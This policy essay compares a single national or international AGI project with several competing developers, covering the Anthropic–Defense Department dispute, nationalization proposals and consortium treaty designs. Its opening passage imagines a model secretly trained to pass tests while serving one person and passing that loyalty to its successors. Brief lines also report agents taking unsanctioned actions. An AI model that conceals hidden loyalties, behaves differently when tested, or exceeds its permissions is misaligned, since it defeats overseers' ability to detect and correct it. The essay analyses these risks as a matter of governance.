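The head of a developer could ask a few trusted engineers to make its next model secretly loyal to him. They would train it to behave normally in tests but to help him when it had a real opportunity. It might leave a backdoor in military software, or overlook his crimes while auditing a government department. The model could then pass the loyalty on when it helped to train its successor, so eventually the engineers might not need to do anything more.

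With several developers, the government could give the same software or accounts to a different company's model and compare the results. This could expose a hidden loyalty that nobody could find by examining the first model, as long as the second didn't have the same loyalty or blind spot. Rival engineers would also be looking for faults, and suspicious customers could leave. A single project could compare two of its own models, but the same few engineers might have access to both.

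Having more developers also means more people who might try to give a model a secret loyalty. Suppose each developer has an independent 5% chance of producing such a model.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one frontier model is disloyal | Chance that every frontier model is disloyal |
|---|---|---|
| One project with one model | 5% | 5% |
| Five firms with one model each | 23% | About 1 in 3 million |

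Which arrangement is safer depends on how much harm one disloyal model could do. If a single model in charge of the armed forces could seize power before anyone reacted, the middle column would matter more, which would favour a single project. If overseers had time to notice and respond with loyal models, the last column would matter more. A government can limit the harm by not giving any one company's model control over critical systems.

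The real difference would probably be smaller than in the table, because the risks are not fully independent. Models distilled from each other or trained on data bought from the same supplier might inherit the same loyalty. If half of each firm's 5% risk came from such a shared source, the chance that every model was disloyal would rise to about 2.5%.

### Replacing rivals with internal checks

A defender of consolidation can reply that the government could design the project with limits on its power. Hadshar and Davidson describe several ways to do this. The project might train and test the basic models, then share versions nearly as capable as its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. It might have to publish its models' capabilities and its analysis of their risks. Congress could also forbid it to lobby, buy advertising or invest in media companies.

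Critics of a single project argue that such checks are easier to revoke than competition. A private company loses money if it stops offering good models, whatever its managers promised. But a rule requiring a single project to share works only if someone enforces it, and by the time the project breaks the rule, it might be powerful enough to ignore the enforcer.

Competition depends on government policy too, since Congress could merge the companies and a president could pressure them. It could also end without any political decision if one company got far enough ahead. But a merger would be public, and shareholders, staff and customers could challenge it. Ending an internal check may take only a private order or firing one official, as happened with the inspector general who reported the Ukraine complaint. A government could therefore remove either protection, but removing competition would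 be more visible.

Hastings-Woodhouse drew on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to propose seven safeguards in case the government creates a single project. She takes no position on whether it should. She does not compare the safeguards with what competing firms do for oversight, so the last column below is this report's assessment of how well they would replace it.

| Safeguard | What it would involve | What it would replace from rival firms |
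|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular risk reports, an emergency channel, a way to dissent and protection for whistleblowers | Part of the protection that a second employer gives |
| Pause protocols | Limits beyond which work must stop, and a power for both staff and leaders to stop it | Nothing |
| Board oversight | Technical experts with legal power to block new training or wider permissions for a model | Some of the independence of separate managers |
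| Audit and risk monitoring | Specialist internal auditors, and a team that measures risk separately from those who manage it | Some of the scrutiny from rival engineers |
| Geopolitics division | Monitoring of foreign projects, and plans for crises such as theft or an internal power grab | Nothing |
| Verification project | Technology to check that countries are obeying limits on AI | Nothing |
| Automated research plan | Limits on AI's role in research, and a plan for using it to improve safety | Some of the incentive to publish safety research |

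The auditors would be the closest substitute for a rival. They could see unreleased models and internal records, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not show each other in 2025. But they would not have a competitor's chance to profit from finding a fault, and they might anger their employer by reporting one. Congress could reduce this problem by paying the auditors from a separate budget and letting them report directly to lawmakers.

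A dissenting researcher would have a representative who could raise a concern without revealing her name. The process would have to resolve her concern as well as record it, which a resignation can't guarantee. But it would not give her another place to work if she lost. The board's independence would depend on who could appoint and dismiss its members. If the president could do both, the board would provide little protection against a president who wanted to misuse the project.

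Hastings-Woodhouse would require technical teams to report at fixed intervals, whenever their effective computing power grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed any of a list of dangerous abilities. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

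CRITIC also shows how one office could become a bottleneck. In 1979 any official could write a warning, but only the National Security Agency could send it to its final recipients. In an AI project, an office with that power could suppress a warning about its own superiors. Automatically copying warnings to Congress and an outside evaluator would make that harder.

None of the seven safeguards replaces the commercial reason to share good models, although the sales scheme Hadshar and Davidson describe partly would. The safeguards also don't give a regulator a second American developer to compare against when the project claims that some precaution is impossible.

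### A tentative verdict

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a merger would probably do more harm than good because of the risks of concentrated power. They call the question very uncertain and think nobody should be confident that merging would be an improvement. They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is larger than the difference between the two arrangements.

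Hadshar and Davidson list several ways they could be wrong, and events since 2024 bear on some of them. China might lack the computing power to respond to an American merger, and its shortage of chips in late 2026 makes this more plausible than it was when they wrote. Regulation might also fail to restrain racing among separate firms, and the White House accord of September 2026 is only voluntary. Both developments somewhat strengthen the case for a single project. But Hadshar and Davidson expect success at regulating companies and success at running a project to go together, so a government that can't write good rules for five companies may also struggle to run one project well.

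They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone with a higher estimate should care more about racing and less about concentrated power. That supports consolidation only if consolidation would reduce racing overall, and counts against it if it would make China race harder.

Aschenbrenner could answer that the verdict hardly matters because a government project is inevitable, and starting one early would at least leave time to prepare. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a merger is coming, though they agree that if it is, it would be better to start designing a good one soon. Rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, they argue, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. A leading company might greatly extend its lead by using AI to speed up its own research, but the government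 could require it to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

The government will probably become more involved in AI development for national security reasons, as Aschenbrenner expects, but it can be deeply involved through contracts and partnerships without merging the companies. The Genesis Mission is an early example, in which the government works with several competing developers without owning any of them.

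## Nationalization and state control of private developers

A government that buys AI from several developers can also use its contracts to control them. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on military use of its model Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from federal business. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours.

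### The terms Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human oversight. The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She found that the usage limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

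In autumn 2025 the defense department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei argued in emails that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract, so the demand applied to Anthropic's rivals too.

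On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

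Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following day Emil Michael, the official who had written the case for it, emailed Amodei about revised contract language and said, "I think we are very close here."

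Agencies including the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs stopped using Claude within days. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of dealing with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

### OpenAI's agreement and the staff who objected

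OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three red lines. The department may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But the contract allows use for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic had refused to accept this kind of wording without its two exceptions.

OpenAI relies partly on controlling how the department runs its models. The models stay in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI operates and can update, and the company says this lets it verify that nobody crosses the red lines. This could be a stronger safeguard than Anthropic's contractual limits if the software can detect surveillance and OpenAI is willing to confront a major customer. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Outsiders can't easily tell who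 is right because the work is classified.

OpenAI asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company and told the government that its rival Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*.

Staff at OpenAI and Google went further. By the day of Hegseth's deadline, more than 200 had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Fortune (2026) put the number at nearly 900 by 10 March. Reece's *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic* (2026) quotes a passage accusing the department of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". The Decoder reported that more than 100 of Google's AI employees also wrote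 to their chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to ask for the same limits. Employees of rival firms filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the dispute.

These protests did not stop Google from making its own deal with the department. By early May about 1,000 people had signed a letter of protest to Google's management. According to Fortune (2026), organising at Google had become harder since Project Maven, a military contract that the company gave up in 2018 after staff objected. Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

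### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A military procurement law (section 3252) | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the department acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
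| Ruling | 27 August: illegal | 25 September: legal, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November | Permanent injunction against the government | Anthropic is asking the full court to rehear the case |

Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded its authority under the procurement law. She wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier but had used the state's power to punish a critic. The department had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin had suspended the measures in March.

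The appeals court refused to suspend the second designation in April, when the country was at war. It described Anthropic's losses as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority found that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. It accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon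 designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two rulings are compatible. The department may exclude Claude from its own contracts, while Lin's injunction still blocks the broader measures (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

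The department has a reasonable argument that an army needs to know what its equipment will do. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. However, every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that alone makes a supplier a risk, officials could exclude almost any of them and choose which to punish. According to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026), Anthropic told the court that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

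### What the refusal achieved

Having several developers makes it more likely that at least one will refuse a government demand, but less likely that refusal will stop the government. Suppose each of four developers has an independent 50% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 94%, but the chance that all four do, leaving the government without a supplier, is 6%. With a single developer, both figures are 50%.

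The companies' decisions partly depend on one another. The open letter was meant to make a joint refusal more likely by showing staff at each company where the others stood. The designation probably made one less likely, because it showed the remaining suppliers what could happen to them if they refused.

The record supports the second effect, the state's ability to turn to a rival, more strongly than the first. Hegseth mentioned the other vendors while threatening Anthropic, and OpenAI and Google both made deals. Anthropic was certainly heard, as its refusal led to a public debate, support from rivals' employees and a lawsuit that exposed the department's emails and its weak case for the designation. But the closest thing to a change in how the military may use AI is OpenAI's list of red lines, which outsiders can't verify. The courts and the press also did much to make Anthropic heard,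 and they could do the same for a sole private developer.

Rivals were not perfect substitutes, however. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, White House officials discussed working with the company, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos despite the dispute. A developer therefore has more power to refuse when it has something its rivals lack. Rivals may also have protected Anthropic from compulsion, because the department would have had a stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act without another supplier.

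Under a single national project, there would be no contract for a developer to refuse, so the same objection would have to come from inside the project.

### The order against Fable 5 and the block on British testing

The government also restricted who could use Anthropic's models and who could examine them. In June 2026, a government order took Claude Fable 5 out of service. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals earlier in the year. This may be the same measure. By November, Anthropic was selling a successor, Fable 5.2.

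The order compelled one company, whereas the government's process for the whole industry was voluntary. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that asked but did not require developers to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release.

A government that can withdraw a dangerous model has a power that outside evaluators lack, and the Fable 5 order showed that officials were willing to use it. But an order against one company does not give other overseers a standard to apply to the next model. If the restriction was based on nationality, it also excluded foreign evaluators regardless of their skill. The order increased the government's control but probably weakened outside oversight overall.

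Officials can more easily order a model withdrawn when there are several developers, because customers can switch to another American model. They might hesitate to withdraw the only one. Having several developers therefore helps if a model is dangerous, but it also makes it easier for officials to punish a company for other reasons.

The effect on oversight is clearer in the British case. Britain's AI Security Institute had usually tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving access to the institute or any other organisation outside the United States. Later that month the White House asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The request covered Claude Opus 5.5 and two new versions of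 GPT-6. A senior American official defended it on the grounds that "they’re American companies".

The administration had reversed the decision by 11 October, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. For the few weeks before that, outside oversight was clearly weaker. The institute, which had caught unsanctioned actions by both companies' agents, does not answer to the American government. American testers may have learned just as much from the models, but they work for the same administration that made the request.

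A single request also restricted the two leading developers, although they have different owners and compete. Access resumed in time for the institute to test Fable 5.2. But Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A treaty or a law requiring access would be harder to reverse than an understanding between officials.

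Two days before the reversal became public, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. These reports could help oversight, especially if outsiders can eventually see them.

### Proposals for public ownership

None of these measures changed who owned the developers. Several politicians and writers want the public to own part or all of them, for different reasons.

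Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 2 June. He wants the public to share in the wealth that AI creates and have a vote in how companies develop it. Three days later, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters. According to Lichtenberg, OpenAI's Sam Altman had been privately pitching a government stake to officials for months and had proposed a public wealth fund in April.

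In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders would have the US nationalize the two companies only if they failed. They argue that expensive models lose their value within months and that free ones are close behind. If investors gave up on the companies, the state could keep their staff and products working for the public.

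In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy owners. He wants the state to take it from them without waiting for a failure, and thinks they should receive no compensation.

| Proposal | What the state would take | How | Who would govern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Sanders | Half the stock of the largest AI companies | A one-time 50% tax, paid in shares | A public fund with votes and board seats |
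| Trump administration | Stakes of unspecified size | Deals with the companies | Not settled |
| Schneier and Sanders | OpenAI and Anthropic, if they fail | Takeover after a market collapse | Congress would oversee research laboratories; public utilities would run the computing |
| Ackerman | The AI companies, without compensation | Seizure, using the Defense Production Act | The public, in principle |

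Under the senator's bill, the companies could keep separate managers, but one shareholder would own half of each. That shareholder might find it easier to arrange a joint slowdown, and its directors could see internal records that regulators can't. It would also have less reason to want one company to expose another's faults, since it would lose money on the exposed company.

Schneier and Sanders would replace much of the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic with scientific cooperation. They would limit each training run according to its cost and public benefit, and make the most important models open and transparent. This would reduce the pressure on the two companies to race each other, though other private developers might remain. The condition for their plan seems further off for Anthropic, which was already profitable, than for OpenAI. According to Lichtenberg, OpenAI's own documents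 projected a $14 billion loss for 2026.

Ackerman's plan faces a legal obstacle, because the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. The plan would also give more power to an administration that had just tried to punish a developer for criticising it. Some readers of Schneier's blog raised a similar objection to his plan, arguing that the current government would use AI for its own ends instead of the public's.

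### Objections, and the case that control will be softer

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that competition reveals which ideas work, while a government that part-owned AI companies would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserved support. He would rely instead on broad taxes and on rules that apply to everyone.

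David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, worries more about political power. He warned that nationalization would speed up "the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward" and could leave America with a Chinese-style social credit system. Lichtenberg also objects that buying shares in companies with heavy losses may amount to a bailout. Under the senator's tax, the government would not pay for the shares, but the public would still own half of a company that might keep losing money.

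Sacks's argument also applies to soft nationalization, in a broader sense of the term than Thierer's. The Defense Department tried to override Anthropic's terms without owning any shares in the company. Thierer's general rules would give officials less room to single out one company, provided officials applied them equally to every developer.

Soft nationalization also looks more likely than a full takeover. A president can set contract terms, issue a designation or ask a company to withhold a model without persuading Congress to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. The companies continue to raise their own money and bear their own losses. The government also has experience with small stakes. Lichtenberg cites an estimate by the libertarian Cato Institute that the Trump administration already holds some form of ownership in about 20 companies, including Intel.

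Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, said in June that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the leading developers, and that he had been warning other executives for six months. A financial collapse or a disaster could lead to nationalization, but the measures the government took in 2026 were all softer than that.

Soft control can be harder for an overseer to monitor than ownership, because a takeover would require a public decision, while officials can make an informal request by phone. Outsiders learned about the British block from press reports, and about much of the Pentagon dispute because Anthropic sued.

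### When the regulator is also the owner or the main customer

A government that owns part of a developer has a financial reason to regulate it lightly. Suppose a public fund holds half of a company worth $1 trillion, and a regulator is considering a delay that would reduce the company's value by 5%. The delay would cost the fund $25 billion. If the fund pays dividends to citizens, voters might object to the delay. A regulator who answers to the same president as the fund's managers could also find it hard to order the delay.

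The senator's bill could reduce this conflict if the regulator were independent of the fund and reported directly to Congress. Non-voting shares would also limit officials' influence over a developer, but the government would still have a financial interest in it and would give up the board seats that might make it easier to oversee.

A government that is a developer's main customer has a different conflict of interest. It wants a capable model with few restrictions, and may treat a safety limit as disobedience. In the Anthropic case, Michael negotiated the contract and then wrote the four-page memo that supplied the government's entire rationale for the designation. An official who has just failed to get the terms he wanted is badly placed to judge whether the other side is a security risk. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief.

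Customers can also improve safety, since an army has good reason to reject an unreliable model. The department and its cloud suppliers test each new version of Claude before using it. The danger is greater when the government decides both whether to buy from a company and whether that company may sell to others. Separate agencies could handle buying and safety regulation, and courts could review both, but under the current system the president can direct most of the officials involved.

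### After the November 2026 elections

When Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January 2027, their committee chairs will be able to summon officials and demand documents about the Anthropic designation, the Fable 5 order and the British block. Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, will also have a better chance of getting a hearing for his bill.

The elections did not change who controls the executive powers used in 2026. Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto legislation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Congress could still narrow the definition of a supply chain risk or set conditions on military spending on AI, especially in a large defence bill that Trump wants to sign. Trump and Sanders both favour some public ownership, but Sanders's bill would take half the companies' stock and give the public voting rights, while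 Trump has described a partnership with the companies. Neither plan seems to have become law by December.

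## International plans for one project or for many

A national project or a public stake in American companies would not give the US government control over foreign developers. American officials faced a similar problem with the atomic bomb, and in March 1946 they proposed giving the most dangerous nuclear work to one international authority. Some plans for AI follow that model, while others would have governments agree on limits and let many developers continue their work.

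### The atomic plan of 1946

Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee behind the proposal. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, led the advisers who wrote it, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report divided nuclear work into dangerous and safe activities. An Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium, run the plants that made material fit for bombs, and do any research on nuclear explosives itself. Countries could do the rest under licence, including medical research and work with small reactors.

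The advisers rejected a simpler scheme in which each country would run its own plants and admit inspectors. The same plant can make fuel for power stations and material for bombs, so the inspectors would have to guess at its owner's intentions. If only the authority could lawfully own such a plant, finding a national one would be enough to prove a violation. The advisers also thought that the authority's engineers would understand how someone might cheat because they built and ran the plants, while an agency that did only police work would struggle to recruit good scientists. The plants would be spread across many countries, so a government that seized those in its own territory would gain no decisive lead and would alert everyone else.

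President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no great power could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear weapons banned and existing ones destroyed first, and it would not give up its veto. In December a UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan never took effect because the Soviet Union did not consent to it.

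Each side asked the other to give up its advantage first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign inspectors and stopped its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviets could also expect to lose most votes in a body full of American allies. Historians disagree about whether better terms would have helped, since Stalin was already determined to have a bomb.

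### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva whose member states share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone. It has never had a monopoly, and American physicists ran a competing collider for many years. A "CERN for AI" can mean a similar shared laboratory, but some people use the name for plans that would merge or outlaw competing developers.

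European proposals are closest to the original CERN. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) describe a public institution that would study how to make AI reliable, build advanced general-purpose models and develop hardware. They estimate that it would need €30–35 billion over its first three years, from the EU, member countries and companies. The first members would be EU countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Member governments would have ultimate control, and two independent expert boards would advise them. One of these boards would oversee the scaling and release of models.

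*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), an Oxford proposal, calls for a frontier AI partnership among "bridge powers", countries outside the American-Chinese rivalry. Its precedents include Airbus, which several European countries set up partly to avoid an American monopoly in airliners. The partnership would add a frontier developer without removing any, so regulators would have a public developer to compare with the private ones.

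The EU has funded much less than this. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for a CERN for AI in 2024, but most of the money has gone into shared computing centres. By October 2025 the EU had chosen 19 "AI factories", where researchers and start-ups can use public supercomputers. European and national authorities planned to invest about €10 billion in such machines between 2021 and 2027. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that the factories lack the scale and concentration needed for frontier AI. The Commission also announced a plan to raise €20 billion for larger "gigafactories", much of it from private investors. By the end of 2025, the closest the EU had come to funding a CERN for AI was RAISE, a virtual institute for AI in science. Its pilot had a budget of €107 million, less than 0.4% of the lower estimate for the full institution.

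Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested that researchers take the last steps towards AGI together, in a body like CERN, while a separate agency watches for unsafe projects elsewhere. This would let companies compete until the most dangerous stage. They would have to agree when that stage had begun, and a company in the lead would have a reason to deny that it had.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, would go further and merge frontier efforts into one civilian project. It would start with a small coalition of companies and countries and grow over time. The members would first build chips and data centres secure enough to resist the most capable states, then agree on a safety plan, and only then combine their work on capabilities. The order matters because a thief could otherwise steal everyone's best methods from one place.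 Brundage argues that the best security engineer and the best safety engineer each help only one company today, possibly not the one with the most capable model. He also thinks a project with a huge lead could take its time, since a reckless outsider couldn't catch up by skipping precautions.

Brundage's project would leave few serious rivals, though he would not necessarily ban other developers. He admits the idea has a low "policy readiness level", partly because nobody has shown in detail why companies and governments would join.

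The strictest plan is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. Unlike shared laboratories, which leave private frontier developers in place, MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on such development by anyone else. Companies could still build narrower systems.

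### MacAskill's consortium

The philosopher William MacAskill also wants a monopoly, but a temporary one with the United States as its largest shareholder. He sets out a draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. The treaty is modeled on Intelsat, a consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members invested in it, received a share of the profits and voted in proportion to their investment.

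MacAskill has two main aims. He wants a developer to have enough of a lead to pause for a few months at a time during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems improve their successors ever faster. He also wants to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence and becoming a dictatorship.

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could join later as ordinary members. Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, would not be a founder but could invest under the name Chinese Taipei. Countries that stayed out but obeyed the limits would get a share of the profits and access to some models, while any that broke the limits would lose all AI-related trade.

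Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations without the consortium's approval. That is roughly 50 times the estimated amount used for GPT-4. To get approval, a developer would have to accept checks that the model was not learning to automate AI research. The consortium could change the limit as methods improved. Under the treaty, there would no longer be several developers at the frontier, but companies could keep competing below the limit.

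The consortium would hire one or more companies to build its models but would own the results. If it hired two, they could still check each other's work, and the consortium would decide how much each could see. A company that lost the contract could not continue frontier work alone.

The project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part. MacAskill suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method that splits a secret so that only a set number of holders can recover it together. In the simplest case, the secret is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and find the secret, but a single point fits infinitely many lines and so reveals nothing. A curve with more bends would require more holders. This method protects stored copies well, but the chips that run a model need access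 to its weights, so the data centres would need their own protection.

Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founders' territory. Every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches for the data centres, so a Dutch minister who believed that the United States was misusing a model could stop it. But if nine people can each shut down the project, one of them may do so by mistake. If each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 37%. MacAskill thinks the United States might refuse this arrangement. A milder version would let each founder destroy only the chips it owned.

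The United States would give up some independence in return for money, foreign researchers and priority access to chips. Other founding countries could also put pressure on it. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold the machines that chip factories need, and several countries could threaten to build a rival developer. MacAskill considers many of these threats far-fetched today. He thinks they would become more likely if governments believed an intelligence explosion was near, and that they wouldn't need to be very credible because the United States would keep most of the control.

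### How the votes would work

The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. The treaty would reserve another 10% for all countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, and major ones need two thirds. The table assumes that every share carries a vote.

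| Who votes in favour | Share of votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 52% | Passes | Fails |
| The United States and the 10% for countries in good standing | 62% | Passes | Fails |
| All nine founders | 67% | Passes | Passes, by a third of a point |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails |

The United States could therefore pass any ordinary decision alone and block any decision, ordinary or major. To pass a major decision, it would need another 14.7 percentage points of the vote, or about 31% of the votes it did not hold. The other eight founders would have about 1.9% each on average, so it would need nearly all of them if it relied on founders alone. It could also make up for a reluctant founder's votes with those of a later member that had bought shares.

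Major decisions include choosing the company, setting limits on the values trained into a model, deploying a model and releasing its weights. The project's policy for scaling up safely would also need a two-thirds majority. These rules favour caution, because a model would stay out of use until enough countries agreed to deploy it. However, the list leaves out internal use, which is where OpenAI's agents caused the trouble in July 2026. If internal use counted as an ordinary matter, the US government could decide it alone.

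The percentages also depend on how the consortium counts shares without votes. If the 23% for later buyers were unsold and did not count, the United States would have 52 of 77 points, or 67.5%, and could make major decisions alone. The same would happen if companies bought at least 22 of those 23 points. MacAskill's summary of the design adds a second condition, that two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, must agree to a major decision, so the United States would always need five partners. The draft treaty leaves this condition out, but adding it would be a simple way to prevent the United States from making major decisions alone.

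### Governments in place of rival firms

When there are several developers, a company that misuses its position has to worry about competitors. MacAskill expects member governments in an international project to restrain one another in a similar way, because each would fear losing power to the others and would insist on checks before joining. He also argues that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want this than a leader picked at random.

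Suppose 10% of such leaders would abuse the project if they could. A single leader with full control would then have a 10% chance of being dangerous. If nine leaders had equal votes and independent motives, the chance that five or more of them were dangerous would be less than 0.1%. But this calculation doesn't fit MacAskill's own voting rules, which would give the American president 52% of the votes and therefore control of ordinary matters. The protection would come from the two-thirds rule, the kill switches and the divided weights.

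Foreign governments in a consortium would be a stronger check on a president than a national project's internal auditors, because the president could not dismiss them. But they would be less able than rival engineers to judge the project's technical work, since their diplomats would have no second frontier model for comparison and might depend on the project's staff to explain test results. A researcher who fell out with the consortium would also have no other frontier employer in any member country. The members could reduce these problems by hiring two companies to develop models and paying for their own technical inspectors.

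MacAskill tentatively called an international project the most desirable feasible option. His main worries were bad or slow decisions, the novelty of the arrangement and the concentration of power, which he thought well-regulated private companies might handle better. In a later footnote he says he has become more hesitant. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve the alignment problem. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly, because that case depends on private competition being unusually dangerous.

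### Plan A and its many developers

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, proposed a very different arrangement in July 2026. Its *AI 2040* is a detailed story about how the United States, China and other countries might delay superintelligence until 2040 under an agreement called Plan A. In the story, the US and Chinese governments make their deal in 2029, a year before AI would otherwise have fully automated AI research. The group recommends this course but does not expect events to follow it.

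In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said governments should buy time, make AI research public, spread AI widely and keep the process reversible. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator, and other countries would be able to verify what those companies were doing.

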